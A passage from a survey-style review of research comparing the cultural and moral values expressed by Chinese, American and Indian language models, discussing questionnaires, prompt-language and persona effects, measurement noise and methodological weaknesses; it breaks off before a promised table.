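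Haslett and colleagues then removed parts of each questionnaire and recalculated the gap. On the MFQ-2, only removing the six Care items narrowed it, by 0.056, or about a third. Americans and models gave Care their highest ratings, while Chinese participants rated it about average. Removing either Loyalty or Authority widened the gap, although one might expect an American lean to show in those items.

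Four questions on the WVS widened the gap most. The models and the Americans found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and found corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits less justifiable. The questions on abortion and divorce had smaller effects. Removing the question on homosexuality, the most influential, closed only about a tenth of the gap, so no single question explains the result. The Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more permissive on that question than the American ones.

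Chinese prompts and a Chinese identity brought the models slightly closer to Chinese respondents. Matching the prompt language to the respondents' nationality raised the WVS cosine similarity by 0.042, and matching the assigned identity raised it by 0.038. On the MFQ-2, the gains were 0.017 and 0.014.

The companies don't publish their training data, so Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about causes. About half of the text on the web is in English, and some Chinese developers may have trained on the outputs of American models. Post-training could also matter, because many developers teach their assistants to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", and avoiding harm is close to what the Care items measure. This explanation fits the WVS less well, because it requires assuming that hitting a child is harmful and casual sex is not, and the two populations disagree on those points.

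The 19 WVS questions are mostly about sex, death, violence and petty dishonesty, so the result is not enough to support Haslett and colleagues' suggestion that Beijing may struggle to spread its norms through AI. China's government requires domestic models to uphold socialist values, but that rule presumably has more effect on how a model discusses the Party or Taiwan.

### Support from other surveys

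*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result with a different survey. It used 24 questions from social psychologist Geert Hofstede's survey, which scores national cultures on six dimensions such as individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power). Five American and five Chinese models answered as an average person from each of 20 countries, in 20 languages.

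The models portrayed these countries in fairly similar ways, so a country near the world average, such as India, could look well represented by accident. To correct for this, the researchers divided each country's distance from the world average by the models' distance from that country's real scores. A high value means that the models portrayed an unusual country accurately. The United States scored highest at 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13. China came eighth at 0.87. The Chinese models portrayed the United States better than they portrayed China. They also portrayed the United States better than the American models did.

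This tests how well a model can play a Chinese or an American person, not how it answers by default. Still, it makes the result of Haslett and colleagues less likely to depend on the questionnaires they used. *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025) also compares Chinese and Western models. It reports persistent biases towards the United States and finds that neither group generalizes well across cultures.

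A study of only China and the United States can show that a model is closer to Americans than to Chinese people, but not whether it is closer to Chinese people than to most other populations. *Whose Values Prevail?*, by Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, found a bias towards WEIRD populations, but also found that some non-Western populations, including those of East Asia and Russia, were represented relatively well.

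### Studies that find a difference by origin

Other researchers conclude that Chinese and American models do have different values. In a four-page workshop paper, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report that Western models consistently put individualistic values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favour relational ones such as harmony. They attribute this to "cultural imprinting", which they think happens during pretraining and again when developers refine a model with human feedback.

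*LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared four Chinese models with four American ones in much more detail, using the framework of GLOBE, a survey that scores 62 societies on nine dimensions from 1 to 7. The first test used GLOBE's own 75 rating items, each placed in 489 business settings. The results mostly reflected how each model used the scale. On every dimension, GLM-4 averaged above 5 and GPT-3.5 averaged around 3 or lower. Haslett and colleagues' subtraction step guards against this problem.

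Karinshak and colleagues therefore put more trust in 900 open questions. In one, a professor can give a bonus point to each student who fills in a course evaluation, or to the whole class if enough students do. All four American models chose the individual bonus, and three of the four Chinese models chose the class bonus. Across all 900 questions, the two groups of models differed significantly on seven of the nine dimensions. The Chinese models scored higher on both of GLOBE's measures of collectivism, one for institutions and one for families and close groups. The American models scored higher on gender equality, planning for the future, kindness, assertiveness and rewarding performance.

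These scores come from a formula that combines the grades four models, two from each country, gave every answer. People graded 144 of the answers to set the formula's weights. GPT-4 received a weight of 0.619 and Claude 0.433, while the two Chinese graders received almost none, so the American models' grades in effect determined how collectivist each answer was rated. The formula also subtracts 0.372 points from every answer written in Chinese. This correction may be sound, since the formula predicted human grades well on 72 other answers, but several of the differences between the Chinese and American models are no larger than the correction. Without it, the assertiveness gap would vanish, the Chinese models would lead on rewarding performance, and the difference in collectivism would be larger.

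Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, wanted material closer to what people really argue about, so they collected 281 statements from the debating website Kialo and linked each to one or more of Hofstede's dimensions. For example, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 generally agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 tended to disagree. The researchers count disagreement as greater acceptance of hierarchy, though a person might also oppose the ban because internships help students find work. They conclude that models reflect the values of the countries where their developers work.

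Their main comparison can't support this conclusion because it includes only the statements on which the two groups gave different answers, which guarantees a contrast. The scores for all statements show a quite different pattern. On power distance, with each model answering in its home language and a maximum score of 2, DeepSeek scored −0.43 and Llama −0.52, while Qwen scored −0.04 and GPT-4.1 −0.10. DeepSeek was also closest to Llama, and Qwen to GPT-4.1, on avoiding uncertainty and on indulgence. From the scores on these three dimensions alone, a reader would probably not group the four models by country.

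Negru and colleagues notice that DeepSeek doesn't fit the pattern. They suggest that it may express another, equally valid side of Chinese culture, such as socialist equality instead of Confucian hierarchy, or that its developers had international users in mind. Either explanation could be true, but if both low and high scores on hierarchy can count as Chinese, it is hard to see what result would count against the claim.

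Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 using a questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Respondents read 40 short descriptions of people, such as a man who wants to be in charge, and rate how similar they are to each one. All three models gave high ratings to descriptions of people who care about others or about nature. DeepSeek gave lower ratings than the other two to people who seek power or success, as Segerer had predicted, which would fit a collectivist culture. He had also predicted that DeepSeek would give higher ratings to benevolence, but it did not.

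DeepSeek's explanations suggest another reading. It wrote that, as an AI, it has no "personal goals, ambitions, or the desire to impress others". Gemini also wrote that it has no personal wish to impress, but added that developers and users judge its performance, and answered "a little like me". The two models seem to differ in whether they treat a questionnaire about ambition as applicable to a chatbot, and this could come from a post-training decision unrelated to Chinese culture. The MFQ-2 has the same weakness, because its respondents also judge how well statements describe them. The WVS questions on whether an action is justifiable avoid this problem.

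### Different from each other, closer to Americans

Much of the conflict arises because the two studies made different comparisons. Karinshak and colleagues mainly compared Chinese models with American models, while Haslett and colleagues compared both with people. On gender equality, GLOBE's human scores are 3.68 for China and 5.06 for the United States. On the open questions, the Chinese models averaged 6.23 and the American models 6.83. The Chinese models therefore scored lower than the American models, just as Chinese people score lower than Americans, but their average was much closer to the American human score than to the Chinese one.

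Across the nine dimensions together, both groups of models were also closer to the American human scores than to the Chinese ones. Calculated from the averages in *LLM-GLOBE*, the Chinese models were 0.87 points from the Chinese scores and 0.66 from the American ones, while the American models were 1.10 and 0.84 points away, respectively. Haslett and colleagues found the same pattern a year later with other questionnaires. Gender equality accounts for a good part of the difference, but the order stays the same without it.

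Five of the seven significant differences between the Chinese and American models run in the same direction as the human scores, but those on assertiveness and loyalty to family and other close groups run the opposite way. In GLOBE's data, Americans value this loyalty more than Chinese people do (5.77 against 5.09), yet the American models score lower on it. Someone who holds the stereotype of a collectivist China would wrongly take the models' result as confirmation.

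The studies also differ a good deal in size and in what they use as a human yardstick:

| Study | Chinese / US models | Questions | Human yardstick | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haslett and colleagues | 10 / 10 | 36 MFQ-2 items and 19 WVS items | 1,032 and 5,165 individuals | Every model with people from both countries |
| Sukiennik and colleagues | 5 / 5 | 24 Hofstede questions | National scores for 20 countries | Models playing a nationality with that country's scores |
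| Karinshak and colleagues | 4 / 4 | 75 rating items and 900 open questions | National scores from 2004 | The two groups with each other, and each with its own country |
| Negru and colleagues | 2 / 2 | 281 debate statements | National Hofstede scores | The two groups on statements where they disagree |
| Segerer | 1 / 2 | 40 descriptions of people | None | DeepSeek with GPT-4o and Gemini |

One or two models per country are too few to distinguish national differences from differences between companies. Even five would be a small sample, and models from the same country can vary widely, as DeepSeek and Qwen do. An earlier comparison by Liu and colleagues (2024) found individualist values in two American models and collectivist values in two Chinese models. According to Haslett and colleagues, its only human respondents were 30 Chinese university students, who served as a stand-in for Westerners.

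The studies that find a difference by origin use open questions and debate statements, which are closer to what users ask and reveal a model's priorities in a way that a rating from 1 to 10 does not. A user could notice the difference in the bonus-point example. Chinese and American models may differ more in the advice they give than in their survey answers. A study that put open questions to ten models from each country, with people from both countries marking the answers, could settle this.

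### How much of a model's answer is noise

A survey score means little if it changes when someone rephrases the instruction. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad measured how often this happens with the ten cultural map questions across twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and another Chinese model, Yi-6B.

For each model and question, they first repeated the same prompt ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine how a program makes its random choices. The standard deviation of these answers is σ_seed. They then asked the question with 30 versions of the accompanying instruction, in neutral, friendly and combative tones, and called the standard deviation of those answers σ_prompt. Finally, they took each model's average answer and measured how far the models differed from one another, which is σ_culture.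 The noise-to-signal ratio for model m and question q is

$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q)+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

If a model's answers vary by 0.3 between seeds and by 0.9 between wordings, and models differ from one another by 1.0, the ratio of noise to difference is (0.3 + 0.9)/1.0 = 1.2. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answer exceeds the typical difference between models, so a single answer isn't enough to conclude that the model differs from the others.

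Of 117 usable pairs of model and question, 49 (42 percent) had a ratio above 1, and the highest was 5.56. Larger models were not always more stable. GPT-4o exceeded the threshold on six of the ten questions, the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two and Qwen2.5-3B on none. The threshold is strict because Nguyen and Ahmad add the two sources of noise. If the sources are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which would put the invented example at 0.95, just under the threshold.

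Tone alone could move a model a long way across the map. The largest shift, 2.41 units for the French model Mistral-7B, was about the distance between GPT-4o and Taiwan in Tao and colleagues' study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the question about homosexuality differently from the reference prompt in 25 of 29 rewordings. The question about God was the least reliable of the ten when the researchers asked about "the role of God", but the sixth least reliable when they used the survey's wording on how important God is.

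Refusals cause a different problem, because a model needs all ten answers to be placed on the map. Llama 3.1-8B did not answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion in any version, and AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride, so neither can be placed. The questions that models refuse are often the ones that separate cultures best, so the missing data isn't random.

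Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell had already questioned three assumptions behind such tests in their 2025 paper *Randomness, Not Representation*. The first is stability, meaning that a result reflects the model and not the design of the test. The second is that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues predicts its agreement on others. The third is that a prompt can reliably steer a model towards a given culture's views. According to Nguyen and Ahmad, Khan and colleagues tested five leading models and found failures on all three.

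For the question of frameworks, the most important finding is probably that a model's views on one issue don't predict its views on another. If a model agrees with Chinese respondents on authority, but that agreement doesn't predict its views on family or work, it shares some of their opinions but not a framework. Na and colleagues found something similar in individual people.

### Which results hold up

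The American lean is the best-supported finding. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the cultural map, including the four Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half. They used only English prompts, but Haslett and colleagues, using different questions, found a lean towards American respondents with Chinese prompts as well. Variations in wording would be very unlikely to push nearly every model in the same direction on the MFQ-2, the WVS ethics questions and the cultural map.

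The noise-to-signal ratio divides by the difference between models. If models everywhere have become alike, that difference is small and the ratio is high, even when each model's position among human populations is fairly clear. A ratio above 1 therefore weakens the claim that Qwen differs from GPT-4o more than the claim that both are far from Chinese respondents. The second claim is still open to some doubt, because Haslett and colleagues' 20 runs averaged out random variation but used only one wording of the instructions per questionnaire and language.

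Claims about particular models are much less reliable. In the neutral tone, the Chinese model Yi-6B was about half a unit from GPT-4o on the map, while GPT-4o-mini, from the same American company as GPT-4o, was three units from it. The smallest and largest of the three Qwen models were more than four units apart. When models from one developer differ that much, a small gap between one Chinese and one American model is very weak evidence about China and America.

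Nguyen and Ahmad also conclude that the Western lean may reflect the survey, as researchers have given it to models, more than the training text. They argue this partly because AceGPT, which had Arabic post-training, did not move towards Arab countries even when they filled in its missing answer with the middle of the scale. But one small model with an invented answer is weak evidence, and its developers only added Arabic to an existing model. The surveys can't separate the effects of English text, distillation and post-training because the tested models differ in all of these at once.

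Almost all of this evidence comes from older models. The newest Chinese models in Haslett and colleagues' sample, such as Kimi K2 and Qwen3, date from 2025. Nguyen and Ahmad ran their Chinese models in July 2026, but those models are older still. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they queried in May 2026, appears to be the only model from 2026 in any of these comparisons. It scored 1.28 on the self-expression axis, compared with 3.66 for GPT-4o, so it was still on the Western side but much nearer the middle. No comparable result seems to exist for a Chinese model released in 2026. Nguyen and Ahmad expect refusals to become more common as developers add safety training. If so, such surveys will reveal less about new models than about old ones.

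## What changes when the prompt changes language or assigns a nationality

An experimenter can hold training fixed by asking one model the same question twice, either in English and then in Chinese, or with and without a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person of a given nationality. The model's parameters don't change, so any difference between the answers beyond random variation has to come from the prompt.

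A model may answer differently in Chinese because it has learned to associate the language with a set of values or an idea of what Chinese people are like, or because it has a weaker grasp of the language. Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. Haslett and colleagues found that prompting in Chinese and assigning a Chinese identity moved their models' answers only slightly toward those of Chinese respondents, while some researchers report large shifts and others almost none.

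### More holistic answers in Chinese

*Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, by Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), reported the best-known shift. Lu, Song and Zhang gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 each test 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese, and reset the model between runs, according to *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026).

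Some tests measured whether the models put the individual or the group first. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" (quoted in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*). In a picture test, they chose a pair of circles whose overlap showed how close a person is to relatives or colleagues. Both models chose circles with more overlap when prompted in Chinese than in English.

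Other tests measured analytic and holistic thinking. In Chinese, the models attributed a person's behaviour more to the situation and less to personality. They were more likely to reject a logically valid argument with an absurd conclusion: everything from plants is healthy, cigarettes come from plants, so cigarettes are healthy. They rated it more likely that two kindergarteners who fight would become lovers as adults. They also more often gave a range of scores or said that the answer depends on the circumstances.

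To show a practical consequence, Lu and colleagues asked GPT for advertising advice. It favoured "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance." when asked in English and "Your family's future, your promise. Our insurance." when asked in Chinese. They see this as a sign that the language of a request can change business advice without the user noticing. But a company that asks in Chinese probably sells to Chinese customers, so a consultant with no cultural leaning might also recommend the family slogan.

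English prompts produced much the same answers as Chinese ones when the researchers added "You are an average person born and living in China." So a cue that China is relevant seems to be enough to produce the effect, even without Chinese text.

Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects are "medium to large by behavioral science standards". A common measure of this kind is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation s:

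$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{Chinese}}-\bar{x}_{\text{English}}}{s}$$

In a study of people, the standard deviation, s, reflects how much people differ from one another. Here it reflects how much one model's answers vary when it repeats the same task, which can be far less. If a model's ratings average 4.5 in Chinese and 4.3 in English, and s is 0.25, then d is 0.8. That is conventionally a large effect, though the averages differ by only 0.2 points. Among people whose ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the same difference would give a d of 0.2. A large d for a model therefore shows that the shift isn't random, but not that it is as large as the difference between Chinese people and Americans.

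### Other models and other tests

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tried to repeat the result with eight newer models, four American and four Chinese. They used 30 to 60 items in each main experiment, compared with Lu and colleagues' 4 to 12 per task. Prompt language had no significant overall effect in any of the four experiments. In the first, models estimated how likely a social situation was to improve on a scale from 0 to 1, and their estimates differed by 0.005 on average between the two languages. Adding a sentence about people's capacity to change raised the estimates by 0.165, about 30 times as much.

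Language did affect individual models' answers, but not consistently. On a seven-point scale, GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5 rated explanations of people's behaviour about 0.18 points lower in Chinese, while Qwen3 rated them 0.57 points higher. None of the eight models judged logical arguments differently in the two languages.

These null results are weaker evidence than they look. Sun and Wang had to write their own test items because Lu and colleagues had not published theirs, and the questions they substituted for the collectivism scales are mostly about whether situations will improve. In their sample prompt, they tell the model not to assume a "cultural background" and to choose the neutral rating when a scenario lacks detail, which discourages the defaults the experiment is meant to detect. They also write that in the behaviour test they asked the model for the answers of an "average Chinese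 person". If the English version included that instruction, we should expect little difference between the languages, given Lu and colleagues' persona result.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, used mostly different tests from the same branch of psychology. They compared GPT-4o with ERNIE 4.5 on eight tasks in both languages, substituting OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Baidu's iRAG-1.0 for the drawing tasks. One task, about an employee who is always late, is similar to one of Lu and colleagues'. Chinese prompts raised the ratings of collective causes from 2.93 to 3.05 and lowered those of individual causes from 4.74 to 4.68. These shifts are in the same direction as Lu and colleagues found, but they are tiny, and only ERNIE showed the one for individual causes.

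In another task, which Ji and colleagues had earlier given to people, the models chose which two of three words belong together. The average score for pairing by relationship was almost the same in Chinese (7.10) and English (7.04), but the two models shifted in opposite directions. ERNIE scored lower in Chinese (5.30) than in English (6.78), the reverse of what the theory predicts. The published averages imply that GPT-4o scored higher in Chinese (about 8.9) than in English (about 7.3), as the theory predicts.

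| Task | Lu and colleagues: GPT-4, ERNIE 3.5 | Hu and colleagues: GPT-4o, ERNIE 4.5 | Sun and Wang: eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining behaviour | Both more situational in Chinese | Small shift the same way | Small shifts in GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5, a larger opposite one in Qwen3 |
| Valid but absurd arguments | Both reject more in Chinese | Not tested | No effect |
| Expecting change | Both expect more in Chinese | Not tested | Language matters only for GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 |
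| Overlapping circles | Both choose more overlap in Chinese | Not tested | Language matters only for ERNIE 4.5 |
| Pairing words | Not tested | GPT-4o more relational in Chinese, ERNIE in English | Not tested |

Hu and colleagues and Lu and colleagues disagree less about prompt language than their conclusions suggest. Their studies share hardly any tasks, and they roughly agree on the one they nearly share. They disagree about how far the pattern extends. Chinese prompts led the image generators to add more objects to a landscape, as East Asians tend to, but led the language models to mention fewer background objects when describing a scene. Na and colleagues found that tests of holistic thinking need not agree in people either. Still, a pattern has to hold across many answers to count as a framework, and this one holds in some tests and reverses in others.

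Hu and colleagues also found that the American models often looked more holistic than the Chinese ones. Across both languages, GPT-4o scored 8.10 for relational pairing and ERNIE scored 6.04. DALL-E 3 added an average of 11.5 extra objects to a landscape, against 8.1 for iRAG-1.0, and drew a slightly higher horizon, another East Asian habit. However, ERNIE mentioned more background objects than GPT-4o when describing scenes. With only one company per country, these results can't show that American models in general are more holistic, but they do make it risky to infer a model's way of thinking from its developer's country.

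Hu and colleagues' own explanation is "machine culture", meaning regularities that come from training and match no human culture. In the clearest example, ERNIE was asked in English how often it would ideally feel various calm and pleasant emotions, and it gave the highest possible rating in all 100 runs. They attribute this to post-training that rewards a relentlessly positive assistant. This is plausible, but they didn't test a model from before post-training, which would have been the obvious check.

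### Telling a model that it is Chinese, Indian or Japanese

The persona sentence that worked for Lu and colleagues raises the question of whether naming a country does more than writing in its language. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, crossed the two. Four OpenAI models and two DeepSeek models took a 24-question Hofstede survey in English and in Chinese, as "an average person", an average American or an average Chinese person. The distance between a model and a country is the sum of the gaps on six dimensions:

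$$D=\sum_{k=1}^{6}\left|x_k-c_k\right|$$

Here x is the model's score on a dimension and c is the country's. Luther and Brown call a distance of 90 or less, an average of 15 points per dimension, a strong alignment. These are the distances to China:

| Model | English | Chinese | English, as a Chinese person | Chinese, as a Chinese person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 128 | 228 | 161 | 230 |
| GPT-4o | 216 | 186 | 115 | 122 |
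| GPT-4.1 | 240 | 89 | 161 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 223 | 213 | 164 | 149 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 299 | 234 | 177 | 243 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 245 | 196 | 171 | 222 |

Switching from English to Chinese reduced the total distance by 15 percent, but by only about 5 percent if GPT-4.1 is excluded. GPT-4 moved 100 points further away. Assigning a Chinese persona in English reduced the total distance by 30 percent. Both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China under all six prompts. Strangely, DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the United States, at 63 points, when given a Chinese persona in Chinese.

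Small movements in these figures mean little. The formulas multiply answers on a five-point scale by 25 to 40, so a one-point change on a single question can move a dimension by 40 points. A model's position also depends partly on what else the researchers tested, because they re-centre each dimension on the range of results in the study. GPT-4.1 was 155 points from the United States in this study and about 108 in a companion study by the same researchers.

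In that companion study, *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) assigned each of eight models six nationalities in turn. Total distance to the named countries fell for seven of the eight, most for Mistral Large, which had started furthest away. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell from 1,037 to 792 points, while Llama 3.1 moved away from the named country for five of the six personas. Across all the models, personas reduced the distance to India by 22 percent, to Japan by 19 and to China by 17. The French persona increased the distance to France, and every model given it ended up closer to Americans than to the French.

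When models played a Japanese person, their errors fit a familiar image of Japanese office life. Their answers gave little importance to free time and were surprisingly strict about company rules. Japan also scores very high on what Hofstede called masculinity, roughly a preference for achievement and competition over care, but the models scored low and the persona didn't raise their scores. In the study with two languages, GPT-5 answering in English as a Chinese person scored −6 on individualism and −9 on indulgence, on scales that should run from 0 to 100. Without a persona, its individualism score was 85 in English and 82 in Chinese, so the persona changed the score far more than the language did.

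More recent models show a similar gap between language and nationality. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey (WVS) questions to four models and compared the answers with those of people interviewed in the same language and country. For India they used Indians interviewed in Hindi, which avoids comparing Hindi prompts with a national average. Besides changing the language, they told the model that the user came from the country, told it to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. They scored each change as

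$$\text{alignment}=d(B,H)-d(R,H)$$

where B is the model's plain English answer, R its answer to the new prompt, H the spread of human answers, and d a distance between 0 and 1. A positive score means that the prompt brought the model closer to the people. These are the averages across 13 combinations of language and country:

| Model | Language only | User is from the country | Answer as a person from there | Predict a person's answer |
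|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the prompt's language changed the answers. GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.137 on average, but about as much away from the local population as toward it. The Chinese-built Qwen3 did worst on this test. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, and Claude did about equally well with all three ways of mentioning a country.

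Hindi prompts about India and Chinese prompts about China were among the more successful combinations. Both populations differ clearly from the models' English answers on prominent topics such as religion, which leaves more room for improvement. Across countries, the models improved mostly on religion, gender roles and work, while trust in institutions and views of democracy remained difficult for them.

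All the scores have a built-in limit because the researchers compare a single answer with a whole population. If a third of people choose each of three ordered options, the best single answer is the middle one, which is 0.33 away from people's answers on average. An answer at either end is 0.5 away. A model that switches to the middle option when a prompt mentions a country can therefore gain up to 0.17 on such a question without knowing anything about that country.

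### Moral dilemmas in Hindi and Chinese

Most of these studies use ratings, which don't have right answers, so they can't show whether a model is simply less capable in one language. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer because it compares models' verdicts on moral dilemmas with human annotators' verdicts. It tested 13 open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

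The UNIMORAL dilemmas have separate human judgments for each language. Farid and colleagues scored the models with weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong and missed verdicts. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese and 0.32 in Hindi. If two verdicts are equally common, a model that always gives the same one scores 0.33, so in Hindi the models did about as badly as if they had ignored the question. Annotators may have disagreed more in some languages, which would make the majority verdict harder to predict, but this effect would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

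The Chinese results test more directly whether Chinese prompts bring out a Chinese moral framework. If they did, models should agree with Chinese annotators most when they read the dilemmas in Chinese. Farid and colleagues translated a Chinese collection, CMoralEval, into the other five languages and kept the original Chinese verdicts. Agreement was highest in Russian, at 0.51, and slightly higher in English than in Chinese. The models didn't do well in any language, so the ranking means little, but Chinese clearly had no special advantage.

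Farid and colleagues also used Llama 3.3-70B to label the ethical theories in the explanations that the best model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave for its verdicts. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges an act by its consequences, was the most common in five languages, including Chinese. In Hindi, reasoning from duties and rules was the most common, with a share of 0.38. They connect this with research on the importance of duty in South Asia. But the Hindi explanations were also shorter, and stating a rule takes fewer words than weighing consequences for everyone involved. On 40 explanations that an expert also labelled, Llama's average error was twice as large in Hindi as in English (0.14 against 0.07).

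The same study uses OLMoTrace, a tool that finds training text matching a model's output, to trace more than 26,000 responses back to training documents. Only about 3 percent of the wording was copied verbatim. The matching documents came from different kinds of sources and cultures depending on the language of the response, but the reasoning was similar in most languages. This fits the idea that models form general moral concepts from varied local text, although a matching passage doesn't prove that the model learned its answer from it.

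### Framework, stereotype or weaker performance

Lu and colleagues attribute the language effect to cultural patterns in the training text. If those patterns amount to a stored framework, a prompt in Chinese should shift answers in the same direction on many different tests and bring them closer to Chinese people's own answers. GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 shifted consistently, but only within one set of tests. The scattered results on other tests count against a stored framework, as do the near-zero scores for language in Wedgwood and colleagues' study, because those scores measure distance to real respondents.

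A model that imitates a stereotype would also shift in the expected direction, but it would exaggerate well-known traits and miss less familiar ones. The persona results look a lot like this. GPT-5's individualism score was impossible, and the Japanese persona lacked the expected competitiveness. Imitation would also explain why asking for a prediction often works better than asking for role play, since a prediction openly calls for beliefs about a group. Chinese prompts without a persona might work the same way if a model infers that the user is Chinese, but the evidence for this is thinner.

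Weaker performance is a good explanation for much of what happens in Hindi. It could also account for some of the holistic answers in Chinese, because a model that reasons less well in Chinese will reject more valid arguments, and the cigarette test would score these mistakes as holistic thinking. Sun and Wang's newer models showed no such difference, as one would expect if better reasoning had removed the errors. But ERNIE, which Baidu built for Chinese users, still shifted in the same direction as GPT-4. If weaker performance were the only cause, ERNIE should have made more of these mistakes in English.

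Adding two sets of questions to these experiments would separate the explanations fairly well. The first would be control questions in the same format but without cultural content, such as valid arguments about made-up objects. If a model also rejects more of these in Chinese, its logic is at fault. The second would cover topics on which the stereotype of a people differs from their survey answers. In the GLOBE data, Americans value loyalty to family and close groups more than Chinese people do, so if a Chinese prompt raises a model's score for such loyalty, the model moves closer to the stereotype of Chinese people and further from their survey answers. The Japanese competitiveness score comes close to this second test, but only for personas, and none of these studies set out to test language this way.

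## How Indian, Korean and Japanese models compare with global ones

Researchers can separate the effect of local training from that of prompting by comparing a regional model with the foreign model it started from. If training on more Hindi text gives a model more Indian values, the Indian version should answer more like people in India. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Fluent but Foreign*, as part of a larger test of six Indian and six global models. They concluded that the Indian models fit Indian values and customs no better than the global ones.

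The six Indian models were Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra, which have 7 to 24 billion parameters. The six global models were GPT-4o and five of similar size to the Indian ones: Mistral 3.1, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma and the multilingual Aya. Four of the Indian models are each built on one of these global models, so the comparison shows the effect of the Indian developers' work fairly directly.

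The researchers asked each question first in English, then in English after telling the model it was an average person in India, and then in Hindi with the instructions still in English. Most of the models followed Hindi instructions too poorly for a fully Hindi version to work, so the researchers report that version only for the opinion test, where the model doesn't have to write an answer.

### The cultural map and 94 opinions

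For the cultural map, each model answered each of the ten questions 100 times. Agarwal and colleagues used the distance between India and the United States as a benchmark. With plain English prompts, every Indian model was further from India than the United States is. They therefore claim that an average American is a better stand-in for Indian values than any of the Indian models.

Telling the models they were Indian moved the global ones about 20 percent closer to India, but the Indian ones only 6 percent. Asking the questions in Hindi moved the Indian models 18 percent closer, mostly because they moved towards the United States, which lies in roughly the same direction as India on the map. Sarvam-M came within the benchmark distance under some prompts, but its French base model, Mistral 3.1, was even closer to India. The second test deserves more weight because the map depends on ten questions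 whose answers can change with the wording.

That test uses 94 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey on which Indians and Americans clearly differ. For each question, the researchers read off the probability that a model assigns to each answer and compare these probabilities with the share of people in each country who chose it. Similarity S is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, so 1 means identical and 0 means no overlap. The main score is the difference between a model's two similarities, scaled by how much the countries disagree:

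$$\mathrm{nCAD}=\frac{S(\text{model},\text{India})-S(\text{model},\text{US})}{1-S(\text{India},\text{US})}$$

The letters stand for normalized Cultural Alignment Differential. Suppose a model's similarity is 0.55 to India and 0.75 to the United States, and the two countries' similarity to each other is 0.5. The numerator is −0.20, the denominator is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the score is −0.40. If the countries' similarity were only 0.2, the denominator would be 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the score would be −0.25. The Jensen–Shannon distance obeys the triangle inequality, so a model's distances to the two countries cannot differ by more than the distance between the countries. The score therefore lies between −1 (fully American) and +1 (fully Indian).

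Sarvam-M scored about −0.22, slightly more American than Mistral 3.1. Krutrim-2 and Nanda also leaned significantly towards American answers, while the other three Indian models were near zero. Agarwal and colleagues count neutrality as a failure in a model built for Indians. With English prompts, no model leaned significantly towards India. The other prompts raised the Indian models' scores by 0.02 to 0.06 on average. With fully Hindi prompts, Aryabhatta and Gajendra leaned slightly but significantly towards India, scoring 0.07 and 0.04.

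One survey question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 53 percent of respondents called it very or somewhat good, compared with 17 percent in the United States. Neither model matched either country's answers. Sarvam-M put 98 percent of its probability on "very bad" and Llama 3.1 put 99 percent, though only 63 percent of Americans chose that answer. This near-certainty may come from post-training that teaches an assistant to support democracy. If so, training on more Hindi text would do little to change it.

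### What happened to the base models

Because nCAD depends on a difference, it can stay the same while a model moves closer to both countries. The separate similarities, which appear in the paper's appendix, give a more mixed picture than its conclusion. This table sets them beside two tests of customs for the four pairs of base model and Indian model:

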